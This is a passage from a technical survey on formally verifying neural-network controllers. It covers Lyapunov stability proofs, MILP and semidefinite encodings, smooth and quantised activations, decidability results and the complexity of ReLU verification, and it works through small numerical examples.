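The solver minimises $J^*(x) - J^*(x') - \epsilon\lVert x\rVert^2$ to check whether it can be negative. For $J^*(x)$, the program only has to contain a feasible plan, because minimisation selects the best one. $J^*(x')$ has a minus sign, so minimisation would select the worst plan unless the program also included the optimality conditions of the plan from $x'$, with a binary variable for each limit. The objective is a difference of two quadratic functions, so the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program (MIQP) with a non-convex objective, which is generally harder to solve than a MILP.

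For a second converter controller, which imitates ordinary MPC, the largest difference was 0.24, and the MIQP proved stability. It computes each command in under 28 microseconds on a cheap microcontroller. The extent of its region of attraction is less clear. The computed outer limit is smaller than the region where the MPC has a solution, and the inner limit, which uses a crude bound on the network's steepness, is much smaller still.

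The direct check also proved stability where an older method could not. The older method requires an error that is small and changes slowly from state to state. On a double integrator, it needed an error below 0.001 to prove convergence, and none of the trained networks achieved that. The direct check succeeded for most of them, including very small ones. It failed for single-layer networks with 8 to 12 neurons, and Schwan and colleagues attribute these failures to chance in the training.

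Solving times rose exponentially with the number of neurons and also grew with the number of limits in the MPC problem, but did not depend directly on the number of state variables. Surprisingly, the MIQPs took less time than the MILP for the larger networks. For comparison, Schwan and colleagues cite a statistical check on a problem of similar size that took about 500 hours and gave only 99 per cent confidence.

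### Learning the Lyapunov function

When there is no baseline, training can produce the certificate along with the controller. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) uses the mixed-integer encoding to learn Lyapunov functions for ReLU controllers. Dai and colleagues train both at once. Their Lyapunov function is

$$V(x) = \phi(x) - \phi(x^*) + \lVert R\,(x - x^*) \rVert_1 ,$$

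where $\phi$ is a network, $R$ is a matrix that training also adjusts, and the last term is a sum of absolute values. Subtracting $\phi(x^*)$ makes $V(x^*) = 0$ automatically. The last term is there because $x^*$ would almost certainly lie inside one of the linear pieces of $\phi$, and a linear function that is zero at $x^*$ is negative on one side of it. The absolute values add a kink with its lowest point at $x^*$. In the worked example, $V(x) = |x|$ consists of this term alone.

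The plant is a third network, trained on simulated data. All three use the leaky ReLU, $\max(z, cz)$ with $0 \le c < 1$, which takes one binary just as the ordinary ReLU does. Training then alternates with verification:

1. Solve one MILP for the largest violation of $V > 0$ and another for the largest violation of the decrease condition. If neither finds a violation, stop.
2. Add the worst state from each program, and any other violating states that the solver found on the way, to a training set.
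3. Adjust the weights of the controller and of $V$ by gradient descent to remove the violations at all states in the training set.
4. Go back to step 1.

A one-parameter version of the worked controller illustrates the loop. Let $u(x) = -k\,s(x)$, where $s(x)$ clips $x$ to $[-1, 1]$. The original controller has $k = 1$. Training starts at $k = 0.7$, with $V(x) = |x|$ and the requirement $|x'| \le 0.95|x|$ on $[-4, 4]$. The solver returns $x = 4$, which moves to 4.1, above the limit of 3.8. Gradient descent on this one state raises $k$. If it stops at $k = 1$, the next verification succeeds. If it overshoots to $k = 2.5$, the state 4 meets the requirement, but the state 1 moves to $-1.3$, whose magnitude exceeds the limit of 0.95. The solver returns this second counterexample, and the two states together restrict $k$ to values between 1 and 2.15, all of which pass verification.

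The overshoot shows why step 1 has to search the whole region again after every change. In a large problem the loop may never end, because each round of training can fix the stored states and break others. The spacecraft-docking queries that Elsaleh and colleagues used to test clause reuse came from such a loop.

Dai and colleagues also tried a second training method that stores no states. It fixes the binaries at the values they have in the MILP's solution, which makes the largest violation an explicit function of the weights, and then follows its gradient. For $k = 0.7$, the largest violation is $1 - k$, so the gradient increases $k$. They tested both methods on a pendulum and on models of a quadrotor drone in two and three dimensions. The table gives the neurons per hidden layer and average times for small regions around the target:

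| System | State variables | Plant | Controller | V | Stored counterexamples | Gradient of the worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 5, 5 | 2, 2 | 8, 4, 4 | 8 s | 224 s |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 7, 7 | 6, 4 | 10, 10, 4 | 16 min | 17 min |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | 10, 10 | 16, 8 | 16, 12, 8 | none in 5 days | 66 h |

Storing counterexamples works well when the state has two dimensions, because a few states can represent the region. For the 3D quadrotor, whose state has twelve dimensions, the method probably overfits to the stored states, though Dai and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive. They ran the 3D quadrotor case only three times, and their average for the 2D quadrotor leaves out two runs that timed out. Larger regions took longer, with up to three hours for the pendulum's full swing and a day for the 2D quadrotor.

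The networks are tiny by machine-learning standards, but the decrease condition for the 3D quadrotor still involves 116 neurons because the program contains $V$ twice. Solving the MILPs is the bottleneck, and it also limits the plant model, since a more accurate model of the 3D quadrotor would have needed a network too large for the solver. The proof covers only the network model of the plant. In simulations with the true equations, $V$ sometimes rose, although the drone always reached its target.

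In simulation, the 2D controller reached the target from 9,996 of 10,000 random starting states, compared with 8,078 for an LQR controller, partly because the LQR design ignores the limits on thrust. The certified regions were smaller than the regions in which the controllers worked, partly because Dai and colleagues fix $V$ before looking for its largest sublevel set. They suggest searching for $V$ and the sublevel set together, which is the subject of *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024).

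### Restricting the query to a sublevel set

Requiring $V$ to fall throughout a box is stricter than necessary, because states in the corners may lie outside every sublevel set that fits in the box. In their tutorial on α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues therefore exempt those states. With $\mathcal{B}$ for the box, the condition for every $x$ in $\mathcal{B}$ is

$$\bigl(V(f(x)) \le (1-\kappa)V(x) \;\land\; f(x) \in \mathcal{B}\bigr) \;\lor\; V(x) \ge \rho .$$

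The new condition requires that, for every state in the box, either the state is outside the set to be certified, or $V$ falls and the next state stays in the box. For the worked system on $[-6, 6]$, the plain decrease condition fails at $x = 5.5$, but the new condition holds with $\rho = 4$ and $\kappa = 0.05$ and certifies all states between $-4$ and $4$. Bound propagation can check the new condition directly, because a part of the box passes once the bounds prove that one of the two alternatives holds throughout that part.

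The same form covers disturbances. With an outside push $w$ on the plant, the worked system becomes $x' = 1.2x + u + w$, and $|x'| \le 0.95|x| + |w|$ on $[-4, 4]$. The push therefore cannot drive the state out of the interval as long as $|w|$ never exceeds $\kappa\rho = 0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$. This limit is exact at $x = 4$, since $3.8 + 0.2 = 4$.

In continuous time, the rate of change of $V$, $\nabla V(x) \cdot f(x)$, replaces its change over one step, and $f$ now gives the state's velocity. The verifier has to bound the gradient of $V$, which α,β-CROWN does by adding the gradient calculation to the network it analyses. It must also check that the velocity does not point out of the box at any state in the certified set that lies on a face. Li and colleagues exclude a small inner sublevel set around the equilibrium. Their conditions guarantee that every trajectory from the outer set enters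 the inner one in finite time and stays there, which may be all that an engineer needs.

### Repairing a controller instead of retraining it

Retraining changes the whole controller, so it can spoil behaviour that was already correct, as the jump to $k = 2.5$ did. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) present ReachECO, which changes individual commands instead. It addresses safety, not convergence, and applies to controllers that divide the state space into boxes, called cells, and issue one fixed command in each. The researchers train these controllers by gradient descent and run them as Boolean circuits.

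ReachECO computes reachable sets forward in time until one of them leads to an unsafe state. It then searches for other commands that would avoid that state. If none exist, as when a car can no longer brake in time, it moves back one step and searches again. Different failures may require different commands in the same cell, so an integer constraint solver looks for one assignment that satisfies all the requirements. A patch to the circuit then corrects the affected cells and leaves every other command unchanged.

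Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with retraining on a car that must not hit the vehicle in front. In this comparison, every method had a description of the states from which a collision is unavoidable:

| Method | Controller | Time (s) | Commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | circuit | 2 | 8% |
| Retraining on counterexamples | circuit | 25 | 97% |
| Retraining on counterexamples | ReLU network | 1,760 | 48% |

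All three ended with a proof of safety. Without the description, ReachECO took 19 seconds and changed 13 per cent of the commands. A local patch for the ReLU network changed only 1.2 per cent of them, but the verifier could not handle the patched network, so its safety remains unproved.

The method also certified three circuit controllers for the spacecraft-docking benchmark, which no reachability tool had solved with its original ReLU controller. The repairs changed at most 3,309 cells in any of the three, less than 0.001% of the total. Some repairs may be unnecessary. One controller for a small vehicle had no failures in 1,000 simulations, yet ReachECO changed 39 of its cells before the proof succeeded. Those cells could have contained rare faults, or the computed sets could have been too large.

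### Semidefinite and sum-of-squares methods

Control engineers proved stability by convex optimisation long before they used neural networks. A semidefinite program optimises a linear objective over symmetric matrices that must have no negative eigenvalues. One use is to write a polynomial as a sum of squares, which proves that the polynomial is never negative. Semidefinite programs have no binary variables, so solving them requires no branching.

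A ReLU controller is not a polynomial, but its command may satisfy a quadratic inequality. On $[-4, 4]$, the worked command always lies between $-x/4$ and $-x$, so $(u + x)(u + x/4) \le 0$. Take $V(x) = x^2$. For all $x$ and $u$,

$$x^2 - (1.2x + u)^2 + 2\,(u + x)\bigl(u + \tfrac{x}{4}\bigr) \;=\; (u + 0.05x)^2 + 0.0575\,x^2 .$$

The right side is a sum of squares, and the last term on the left is never positive for this controller, so $x^2 - (1.2x+u)^2 \ge 0.0575x^2$ and $V$ falls at every step. A semidefinite program would find the multiplier 2. The proof is a single identity that a reader can check by hand, and it holds all the way to the origin without excluding a ball around it.

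These methods can design a controller as well as check one. For a linear plant, standard equations give the LQR together with a quadratic Lyapunov function. For a plant with polynomial equations, Dai and colleagues cite earlier work that used sum-of-squares programming to find a polynomial controller and a polynomial $V$.

Hu and colleagues note that such formulations usually restrict the controller to linear or other fixed forms and $V$ to quadratics or polynomials of fixed degree. If the controller and $V$ are both neural networks, the conditions are no longer convex and the standard tools do not apply. Polynomials also become unwieldy as the number of state variables grows. With 12 state variables, a cubic plant and a $V$ of degree four, $V(f(x))$ has degree 12, and a general sum-of-squares proof needs a matrix with 18,564 rows.

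For a trained ReLU network, semidefinite programs give approximate bounds with less computation than exact methods. The proof above assumes only that the command lies between $-x/4$ and $-x$, so it covers every controller within those limits. This does not weaken the result in one dimension, but with many neurons the inequalities can allow behaviour that the network never produces, and the proof may then fail for a stable system. A failed proof also gives the engineer no state to retrain on, whereas an exact solver returns a counterexample.

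## Activation functions other than ReLU

The exact encodings of a controller all depend on the ReLU consisting of two linear pieces. Solvers can treat other piecewise-linear activation functions just as exactly. Smooth functions such as tanh are not piecewise linear, so a verifier for a network that uses them has to accept some approximation.

The worked controller $u(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(x+1) + \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ equals $-\text{hardtanh}(x)$, where hard tanh clips a number to the range from $-1$ to $1$. Its smooth counterpart, $u(x) = -\tanh(x)$, needs only one hidden neuron. It also opposes the state, but it approaches its limits of $1$ and $-1$ without reaching them.

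### Functions made of straight pieces

Three common functions reduce to ReLUs, so the encodings for ReLU networks cover them without change:

| Function | Definition | The same function in ReLUs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU | max(z, cz), with 0 ≤ c < 1 | cz + (1 − c) ReLU(z) |
| Hard tanh | z clipped to [−1, 1] | ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1 |
| Max pooling, two values | max(p, q) | q + ReLU(p − q) |

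Max pooling outputs the largest of a group of neighbouring values and is mostly used in networks that process camera images. Expressing the maximum of four values takes three ReLUs, applied one after another.

The sign function outputs $1$ for $z \ge 0$ and $-1$ for $z < 0$. Because of the jump, no combination of ReLUs can reproduce it, but an SMT solver can state the two cases directly. For a MILP solver with neuron bounds $l < 0 < u$, the encoding is

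$$a = 2d - 1, \qquad l\,(1-d) \;\le\; z \;\le\; u\,d, \qquad d \in \{0,1\}.$$

At $z = 0$ this encoding allows both outputs, so the verifier may report a false counterexample there.

For piecewise-linear networks, solvers can in principle decide much more than the usual queries. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) proves that an algorithm can decide even properties of ReLU networks that alternate "for every" and "there exists" quantifiers.

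### Why tanh, sigmoid and GELU do not fit

The most common smooth activation functions are

$$\tanh(z) = \frac{e^z - e^{-z}}{e^z + e^{-z}}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \text{GELU}(z) = z\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most $z$. A finite formula of linear inequalities, joined by "and", "or" and "not", can only describe shapes with flat sides. None of these three curves is straight on any interval.

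Allowing multiplication would not be enough. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic with addition, multiplication and order on the real numbers is decidable, meaning that some algorithm settles every statement in it. This is why Mosaic could be complete for polynomial conditions on ReLU networks. But the exponential function is not part of that arithmetic, and no polynomial formula can define it. A theorem of Lindemann and Weierstrass from 1885 implies that $e^z$ is transcendental, so not a root of any polynomial with rational coefficients, whenever $z$ is a nonzero rational number. The same follows for $\tanh(z)$. A solver that calculates with exact fractions therefore cannot even write down the command $-\tanh(1) = -0.76159\ldots$

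### Is exact verification possible at all?

Nobody knows whether a complete verifier for tanh networks can exist. Logicians have been trying since the 1950s to answer Tarski's question of whether real arithmetic, with addition and multiplication, remains decidable when the exponential function is added. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) showed that the answer is yes if and only if an algorithm exists that decides every query about networks that may use the ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh and the logarithmic activation $\ln(1 + \text{ReLU}(z))$.

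An algorithm for Tarski's arithmetic could decide the network queries, because all four activations can be defined using exponentials. The reverse direction is harder to prove because a network multiplies variables only by constants, whereas Tarski's arithmetic also multiplies variables by each other. The logarithmic activation helps here because logarithms turn products into sums. Few real networks use this activation, and the theorem does not show that queries about tanh alone are equally hard. The theorem does not cover GELU, because $\Phi$ is an integral that has no formula in exponentials.

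The underlying difficulty is recognising when a network's largest command exactly equals the threshold. Calculating more digits will eventually reveal any difference, but it can never prove that there is none. Schanuel's conjecture would help by limiting the coincidences that can occur. It states that if $z_1, \dots, z_n$ are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least $n$ of the $2n$ numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n, e^{z_1}, \dots, e^{z_n}$ are algebraically independent, meaning that they satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) explains that the conjecture would make Tarski's arithmetic with exponentials decidable, and with it every query about sigmoid networks. The paper also proves, without the conjecture, that queries about networks with a single hidden layer are decidable under mild assumptions on the weights,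 when each input lies in a given interval.

The question was still open in late 2026. Kojelis and Lutz (2026), in *Constant-Depth Rational-Weight GNNs and their Connection to Schanuel's Conjecture*, call Schanuel's conjecture a famous unsolved problem. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) describes the decidability of real arithmetic with exponentials as only conjectured.

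Real arithmetic with the sine function is known to be undecidable. Isac and colleagues cite a proof for real arithmetic with the exponential, the sine and the constants $\pi$ and $\log 2$. Hu and colleagues say that verification over an unbounded state space is undecidable for tanh too, but no one has proved this.

Even where an algorithm exists, exact answers can be hard to compute. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) summarises results by Wurm for several activations, including arctan and ELU, which equals $z$ for positive $z$ and $e^z - 1$ for negative $z$. Exact verification with these activations is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which most experts believe is harder than the NP-complete problems. Giving up exactness makes verification easier in theory as well as in practice. The same paper proves that a robust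 version of the problem is only NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and GELU, as exact verification is for ReLU networks.

### Enclosing the curve between straight lines

The oldest workaround is to replace the activation function with straight lines above and below its curve, as *OVERT* does for the equations of a plant. For positive $z$, tanh is concave, so a chord between two of its points lies below the curve and a tangent lies above it. For negative $z$, the chord lies above the curve and the tangent below it. Since the exact values of tanh are transcendental, the tool must also round the lower line down and the upper line up.

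The chord from $z = 1$ to $z = 2$ lies at most 0.043 below the curve. Splitting the interval at its midpoint gives two chords with gaps of at most 0.015 and 0.007. The average of these two bounds is about a quarter of the original bound, as with the enclosure of $x^2$.

An enclosure can cause a false alarm. Suppose an engineer replaces the worked controller with its smooth version and wants to prove that the two commands differ by less than 0.25 for $x$ in $[0, 2]$. The largest difference is $1 - \tanh(1) = 0.238$, at $x = 1$. A single chord from 0 to 2 has a slope of 0.482, so the enclosure allows tanh to be as low as 0.482 at $x = 1$, and the solver reports a possible difference of 0.518. Evaluating the two controllers at $x = 1$ shows that the alarm is false but does not prove the property. With two chords that meet at $x = 1$, the enclosure is exact there, so the bound falls to 0.238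 and the proof succeeds.

Any fixed enclosure is sound but incomplete. By refining the enclosure, a verifier can prove every property that holds with some margin, because refinement can make the enclosure arbitrarily tight.

A crude enclosure of tanh is sometimes enough. With the smooth controller, the plant's next state is $x' = 1.2x - \tanh(x)$, which has the same sign as $x$. The Lyapunov function $V(x) = |x|$ therefore falls by $\tanh(x) - 0.2x$ at each step from a positive state. On $[0.1, 4]$, a single chord bounds tanh from below. The chord minus $0.2x$ is linear, so its minimum is at an endpoint. It equals 0.080 at $x = 0.1$ and 0.199 at $x = 4$, so $V$ falls at every step from a state in $[0.1, 4]$ and, by symmetry, from a state in $[-4, -0.1]$.

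Each extra piece typically adds a binary variable to the MILP. Ivanov and colleagues compared a MILP over piecewise-linear sigmoids with Verisig, which turns the network into differential equations. They tested both on networks of increasing size that drive an underpowered car up a hill. At similar accuracy, the MILP was faster for small networks and for those with few layers. Its running time grew exponentially with depth, but Verisig's grew linearly because Verisig repeats the same calculation for each layer.

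### dReal and delta-completeness

An SMT solver can also keep the true formula for tanh and tolerate a small error in its answer. The best-known solver of this kind is dReal. The user supplies a bounded region, constraints of the form $f(x) \ge 0$ and a small positive number $\delta$. The solver then returns one of two answers:

- "unsatisfiable", which means that no state in the region meets the constraints;
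- "delta-satisfiable", which means that some state meets the relaxed constraints $f(x) \ge -\delta$.

A solver is delta-complete if it always returns either "unsatisfiable" or "delta-satisfiable". An "unsatisfiable" answer proves that the original query has no solution, so the tolerance never causes the solver to verify a false property. A "delta-satisfiable" answer may be a false alarm, because when the original query has no solution but the relaxed one does, both answers are correct and the solver may return either.

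For example, no $x$ in $[-2, 2]$ makes the command $-\tanh(x)$ reach 0.97, because its largest value is 0.964, at $x = -2$. With $\delta = 0.001$, the solver must report the query unsatisfiable. With $\delta = 0.01$, a command of at least 0.96 is enough, so the solver may return $x = -2$. The engineer can evaluate the controller there, see that the command is below 0.97, and run the query again with a smaller $\delta$.

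This tolerance avoids the problem of ties, because the solver may return "delta-satisfiable" and stop when a value is so close to the threshold that it cannot determine whether the value reaches the threshold. Ivanov and colleagues use this to show that reachability for sigmoid networks of any depth is delta-decidable, whether or not Schanuel's conjecture is true.

The search relies on interval constraint propagation:

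1. Take a box of states and use each constraint to cut away parts of the box that cannot satisfy it.
2. If nothing is left, discard the box.
3. If the remaining box is small enough that the constraints hold up to the tolerance, return it as delta-satisfiable.
4. Otherwise, cut the box in half and treat each half in the same way.

In the query above, a command of at least 0.97 requires $\tanh(x) \le -0.97$, so $x \le -2.09$. This range lies outside $[-2, 2]$, so the first step removes the whole box. If the threshold were 0.9, the same calculation would shrink the box to $[-2, -1.47]$, and every state in it would be a counterexample.

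The method's weakness is that interval arithmetic treats repeated occurrences of a variable as independent. To prove that $V$ falls, the solver must show that $\tanh(x) - 0.2x$ is positive. On a box from $p$ to $q$, it subtracts the largest value of the second term from the smallest value of the first, giving the lower bound $\tanh(p) - 0.2q$. This is positive on $[1.2, 4]$, $[0.25, 1.2]$ and $[0.1, 0.25]$, so three boxes cover everything from 0.1 to 4. Closer to the origin, the bound is positive only if the box's upper end is at most about five times its lower end, so no finite number of boxes reaches zero. Any box that contains the origin gives a negative bound, however small the box is.

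Hu and colleagues, who verify their Lyapunov conditions with dReal, leave out a ball around the origin for this reason. States just outside the ball are still the hardest to verify, so during training they concentrate their search for counterexamples there. They also advise against requiring too small a decrease in $V$, because a margin below the solver's tolerance can stall the verification.

Inside the ball, the error of their linear approximation depends on the largest second derivative, which they estimate from densely sampled points. The true maximum could be larger than the sampled one, so this step leaves a gap in an otherwise formal proof. The gap is easy to avoid for the smooth controller in the worked example, because $x - \tanh(x)$ lies between 0 and $x^3/3$ for positive $x$. The next state therefore satisfies $|x'| \le 0.204\,|x|$ whenever $|x| \le 0.1$, and the state converges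 to zero.

### Branch and bound on smooth functions

Bound propagation needs only a linear upper and lower bound for every operation, so it works for smooth networks as well. Li and colleagues list tanh, sigmoid and GELU among the functions that α,β-CROWN supports, along with hard tanh, sines, divisions and products. For a product $xy$ with $x$ in $[l_x, u_x]$ and $y$ in $[l_y, u_y]$, one of the lower bounds is

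$$xy \;\ge\; l_y x + l_x y - l_x l_y,$$

which follows from $(x - l_x)(y - l_y) \ge 0$. The verifier can therefore handle the controller, a nonlinear plant and the Lyapunov function in one calculation.

The lines that bound an activation function depend on its curvature. When the input range lies on one side of zero, tanh is either convex or concave throughout, so a chord and a tangent suffice. When the range contains zero, the verifier has to choose lines that stay valid on both sides. GELU has two inflection points, at $\pm\sqrt{2}$, so it requires more cases.

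If the bounds are too loose, the verifier branches. Splitting a ReLU at zero makes both parts linear, but a smooth neuron has no point that does this. GenBaB, which extends α,β-CROWN's branching to general nonlinear functions, splits the input range of such a neuron at a chosen point and recomputes the lines for each part. In the comparison of the two controllers on $[0, 2]$, splitting the input of tanh at 0.5 lowers the bound on the difference from 0.518 to 0.371, which is still above the limit of 0.25, but splitting at 1 lowers it to 0.238 and proves the property.

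Linear bounds also work better than intervals near the origin. On $[0, 4]$, the chord of tanh has a slope of 0.25, so $\tanh(x) - 0.2x$ is at least $0.05x$. This bound shows that $V$ does not rise at any state in the interval, whereas interval arithmetic fails on every box that contains zero. Li and colleagues, who develop α,β-CROWN, state that it can handle many of dReal's queries and scales much better because it uses a GPU. The example shows that linear bounds are also a reason for this advantage, independent of hardware.

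However, splitting never makes a smooth neuron exact, so the verifier may run out of time when a property holds without any margin, as the Lyapunov condition does at the equilibrium. In an introductory example, Li and colleagues deal with this by requiring the expression that should be negative to stay below $10^{-6}$ instead of below zero. Unlike a larger $\delta$ in dReal, which can only cause more false alarms, a larger tolerance here weakens the property that the verifier proves. Like the tolerance that Dai and colleagues accept, this one can hide tiny increases of $V$ near the equilibrium.

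### Quantised networks

A quantised network stores its weights and intermediate values as small integers, often eight bits each, so that it can run on cheap hardware without floating-point arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies and adds integers, divides the sum by a power of two, rounds the result and clips it to the available range. Rounding replaces each sloped segment with a series of flat steps, so the real-valued encoding no longer describes the network exactly.

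A MILP solver can represent the rounding with an integer variable. If the neuron divides the sum $s$ by $2^k$ and rounds down to $q$, the constraints are

$$2^k q \;\le\; s \;\le\; 2^k q + 2^k - 1, \qquad q \text{ an integer}.$$

Clipping can be encoded in the same way as hard tanh. Relaxations and branch and bound still apply, but the problem is harder than for a ReLU network because an eight-bit integer variable can take 256 values, compared with two for a binary variable. Even a stable neuron, which needs no binary variable in a ReLU network, needs an integer variable for the rounding.

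An SMT solver can instead use the theory of bit-vectors, which represents numbers as fixed-length strings of bits. The solver usually translates the whole calculation into a Boolean formula. The formula reproduces the hardware's behavior exactly, including overflow, which turns $127 + 1$ into $-128$ in signed eight-bit arithmetic. But the translation hides the linear structure that makes relaxations effective, and it needs many Boolean variables. A network of the size used in ACAS Xu has 13,000 weights, and each adds a small multiplication circuit to the formula.

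Queries about quantised networks are always decidable, because a network has only finitely many possible inputs. This is true even with tanh, which at eight bits is a table of 256 entries. Checking every input is rarely practical, however, since even five eight-bit inputs have about 1.1 trillion combinations. The neuron that computes a Boolean "or" also works with integers, so the problem remains NP-hard. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved in 2021 that if the property may be any bit-vector formula, in a notation that lets short formulas describe very long strings of bits, the problem becomes PSPACE-hard, which most experts believe to be harder still.

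Rounding can also change the behaviour of the closed loop. Suppose the controller in the worked example rounds the measured state to the nearest multiple of 0.25. At $x = 0.12$, it measures 0 and gives no command, so the state grows to 0.144. It then measures 0.25 and pushes the state to $-0.077$, after which the state grows in the negative direction. The state never settles at zero, although the unrounded controller provably converges. A weaker property still holds, which is that the interval $[-0.15, 0.15]$ is invariant.

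Designers can also quantise a controller's inputs to make it easier to verify. Kresse and colleagues report that even strong quantisation often reduces performance only slightly on standard control tasks. Their circuit controllers consist mainly of lookup tables, each of which stores an arbitrary Boolean function of six inputs in 64 bits. Quantisation divides the input space into cells, each with a fixed command, so the verifier can look up the command and only has to enclose the motion of the plant. However, the number of cells can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

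### Using ReLU from the start

An engineer who expects to verify a controller could avoid smooth activation functions. With ReLUs, an exact solver eventually decides every linear query about the network, and any counterexample it finds is real up to the solver's numerical tolerance. Avoiding smooth functions has no drawback for some tasks. For example, the MPC law of a linear plant with quadratic costs is piecewise affine, so a ReLU network suits it better than a smooth one.

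Smooth functions have practical advantages. Hu and colleagues put a scaled tanh at the output of their controller, which keeps the command within the actuator's limits whatever the weights are. Hard tanh enforces the same limits and has an exact encoding, but its slope is zero once it saturates, so saturated states contribute nothing to the gradient during training. Tanh still has a small slope there. The kinks of a ReLU network also make the response change abruptly. In the worked controller, the command changes by 0.1 for every 0.1 change in the state up to $x = 1$ and then stops changing, whereas in the smooth version the response fades gradually.

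The choice of activation function also affects stability proofs near the equilibrium. Hu and colleagues' analysis inside the ball around the equilibrium requires activation functions with continuous second derivatives, which the ReLU lacks at zero. This is harmless if every neuron is clearly on or off at the equilibrium, because Karg and Lucia's linear analysis then applies. It is a problem if a kink passes through the equilibrium, as every first-layer kink does when the ReLU network has no biases and the equilibrium is at the origin.

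Replacing tanh with hard tanh in a trained network can change each neuron's output by up to 0.238, and later layers can amplify the change, so the engineer would have to retrain the network. Whether retraining is worthwhile depends largely on the plant. If the plant is linear, or if the property concerns only the controller's output, ReLUs make an exact verdict possible. If the plant's equations contain sines or products, the verifier has to enclose those functions anyway, so changing the activation function removes only part of the approximation.

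## How large a controller can be verified

An exact solver eventually decides every linear query about a ReLU network, but this can take anywhere from seconds to impractically long. The number of neurons is a poor predictor of the time needed. In the 2026 verification competition, one tool proved every query about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while most tools proved nothing about a drone controller whose benchmark network has 275 parameters.

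### Encoding a Boolean formula as a network

A problem belongs to the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would give one for every problem in NP. Katz and colleagues start their NP-completeness argument from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three Boolean variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause true.

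The single neuron that computes an "or" can check a clause, but only if its inputs are 0 or 1. A network accepts all real numbers, so an input of 0.5 could stand for a variable that is neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues tried to keep every input $x$ close to 0 or 1 by requiring, for a small number $\varepsilon$,

$$\max(0, \varepsilon - x) + \max(0, x - 1 + \varepsilon) \le \varepsilon .$$

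This inequality holds for every $x$ between 0 and 1, so it excludes nothing. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repaired the proof and showed that a single hidden layer is enough. For a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses, their network computes

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Bigl[\text{ReLU}\bigl(\tfrac12 - x_i\bigr) + \text{ReLU}\bigl(x_i - \tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr] - \sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{ReLU}\bigl(1 - s_j(x)\bigr),$$

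where $s_j(x)$ adds up the three entries of clause $j$, counting $x_i$ for a plain variable and $1 - x_i$ for a negated one. The query is whether $N(x)$ can reach $n/2$ when every input lies between 0 and 1.

Each square bracket equals $|x_i - \tfrac12|$, which is at most $\tfrac12$ and reaches that value only at 0 and 1. The first sum therefore reaches $n/2$ only if every input is 0 or 1. For such inputs, the neuron for a clause outputs 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. So $N(x)$ can reach $n/2$ exactly when some assignment makes every clause true.

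For example, the formula "($p$ or $q$ or $r$) and (not $p$ or not $q$ or $r$)" gives a network with eight neurons and a threshold of 1.5. The input $(1, 0, 0)$ makes both clauses true and gives an output of 1.5. At $(0, 0, 0)$ the first clause is false and the output is 0.5. At $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ the output is 0.

This query has the same form as asking whether a command can reach 1.1, so even questions that simple are hard in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even if all weights and biases come from three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number), or if no neuron has more than two inputs with nonzero weights. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that even approximating a network's largest output within any constant factor is NP-hard.

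NP-completeness also requires that a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Katz and colleagues proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it, but they did not show that at least one counterexample would have few enough digits to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are on and which are off. With that pattern fixed, the query is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. Linear programming theory also guarantees that if a solution exists, there is one with reasonably few digits, which supplies the step missing from the original argument.

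The proof also shows that the difficulty comes from neurons that can switch between active and inactive. If only $k$ neurons can switch, a solver can try all $2^k$ patterns, solving one linear program for each. For a fixed $k$, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the network.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These theorems concern the hardest networks of each size, and engineers do not train networks to be hard to verify. Even networks built from 3-SAT formulas can be manageable. The 2026 competition included 100 such networks, which encode random formulas with 2 to 100 variables, to catch tools that return wrong verdicts. Four tools decided all 100 within the limit of about 100 seconds per query. Random formulas of this size are also easy for modern SAT solvers, so the result does not extend to much larger ones.

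*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that random noise in a network's weights does not make exact verification easy, so hard networks do not depend on exact coincidences among their weights, which training would be unlikely to produce.

The number of inputs is a more useful difference. The encoding above needs one input for every Boolean variable, so a hard formula produces a network with hundreds or thousands of inputs, whereas a typical controller has fewer than a dozen. Ferlez and Shoukry prove in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that, for a fixed number of inputs, the time to verify a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with its number of neurons.

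The argument is geometric. Each neuron switches where its pre-activation is zero, which is a point on a line, a line in a plane or, in general, a hyperplane. In $d$ dimensions, $n$ hyperplanes create at most

$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

regions, and the network is affine in each. An algorithm can list the regions in polynomial time and solve a linear program for each output condition in every region. The worked controller has $n = 2$ and $d = 1$, so the formula gives $1 + 2 = 3$ regions, the three pieces in its table. For 300 neurons in one layer, the limits are:

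| Inputs | Possible regions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 301 |
| 2 | 45,151 |
| 5 | about 20 billion |
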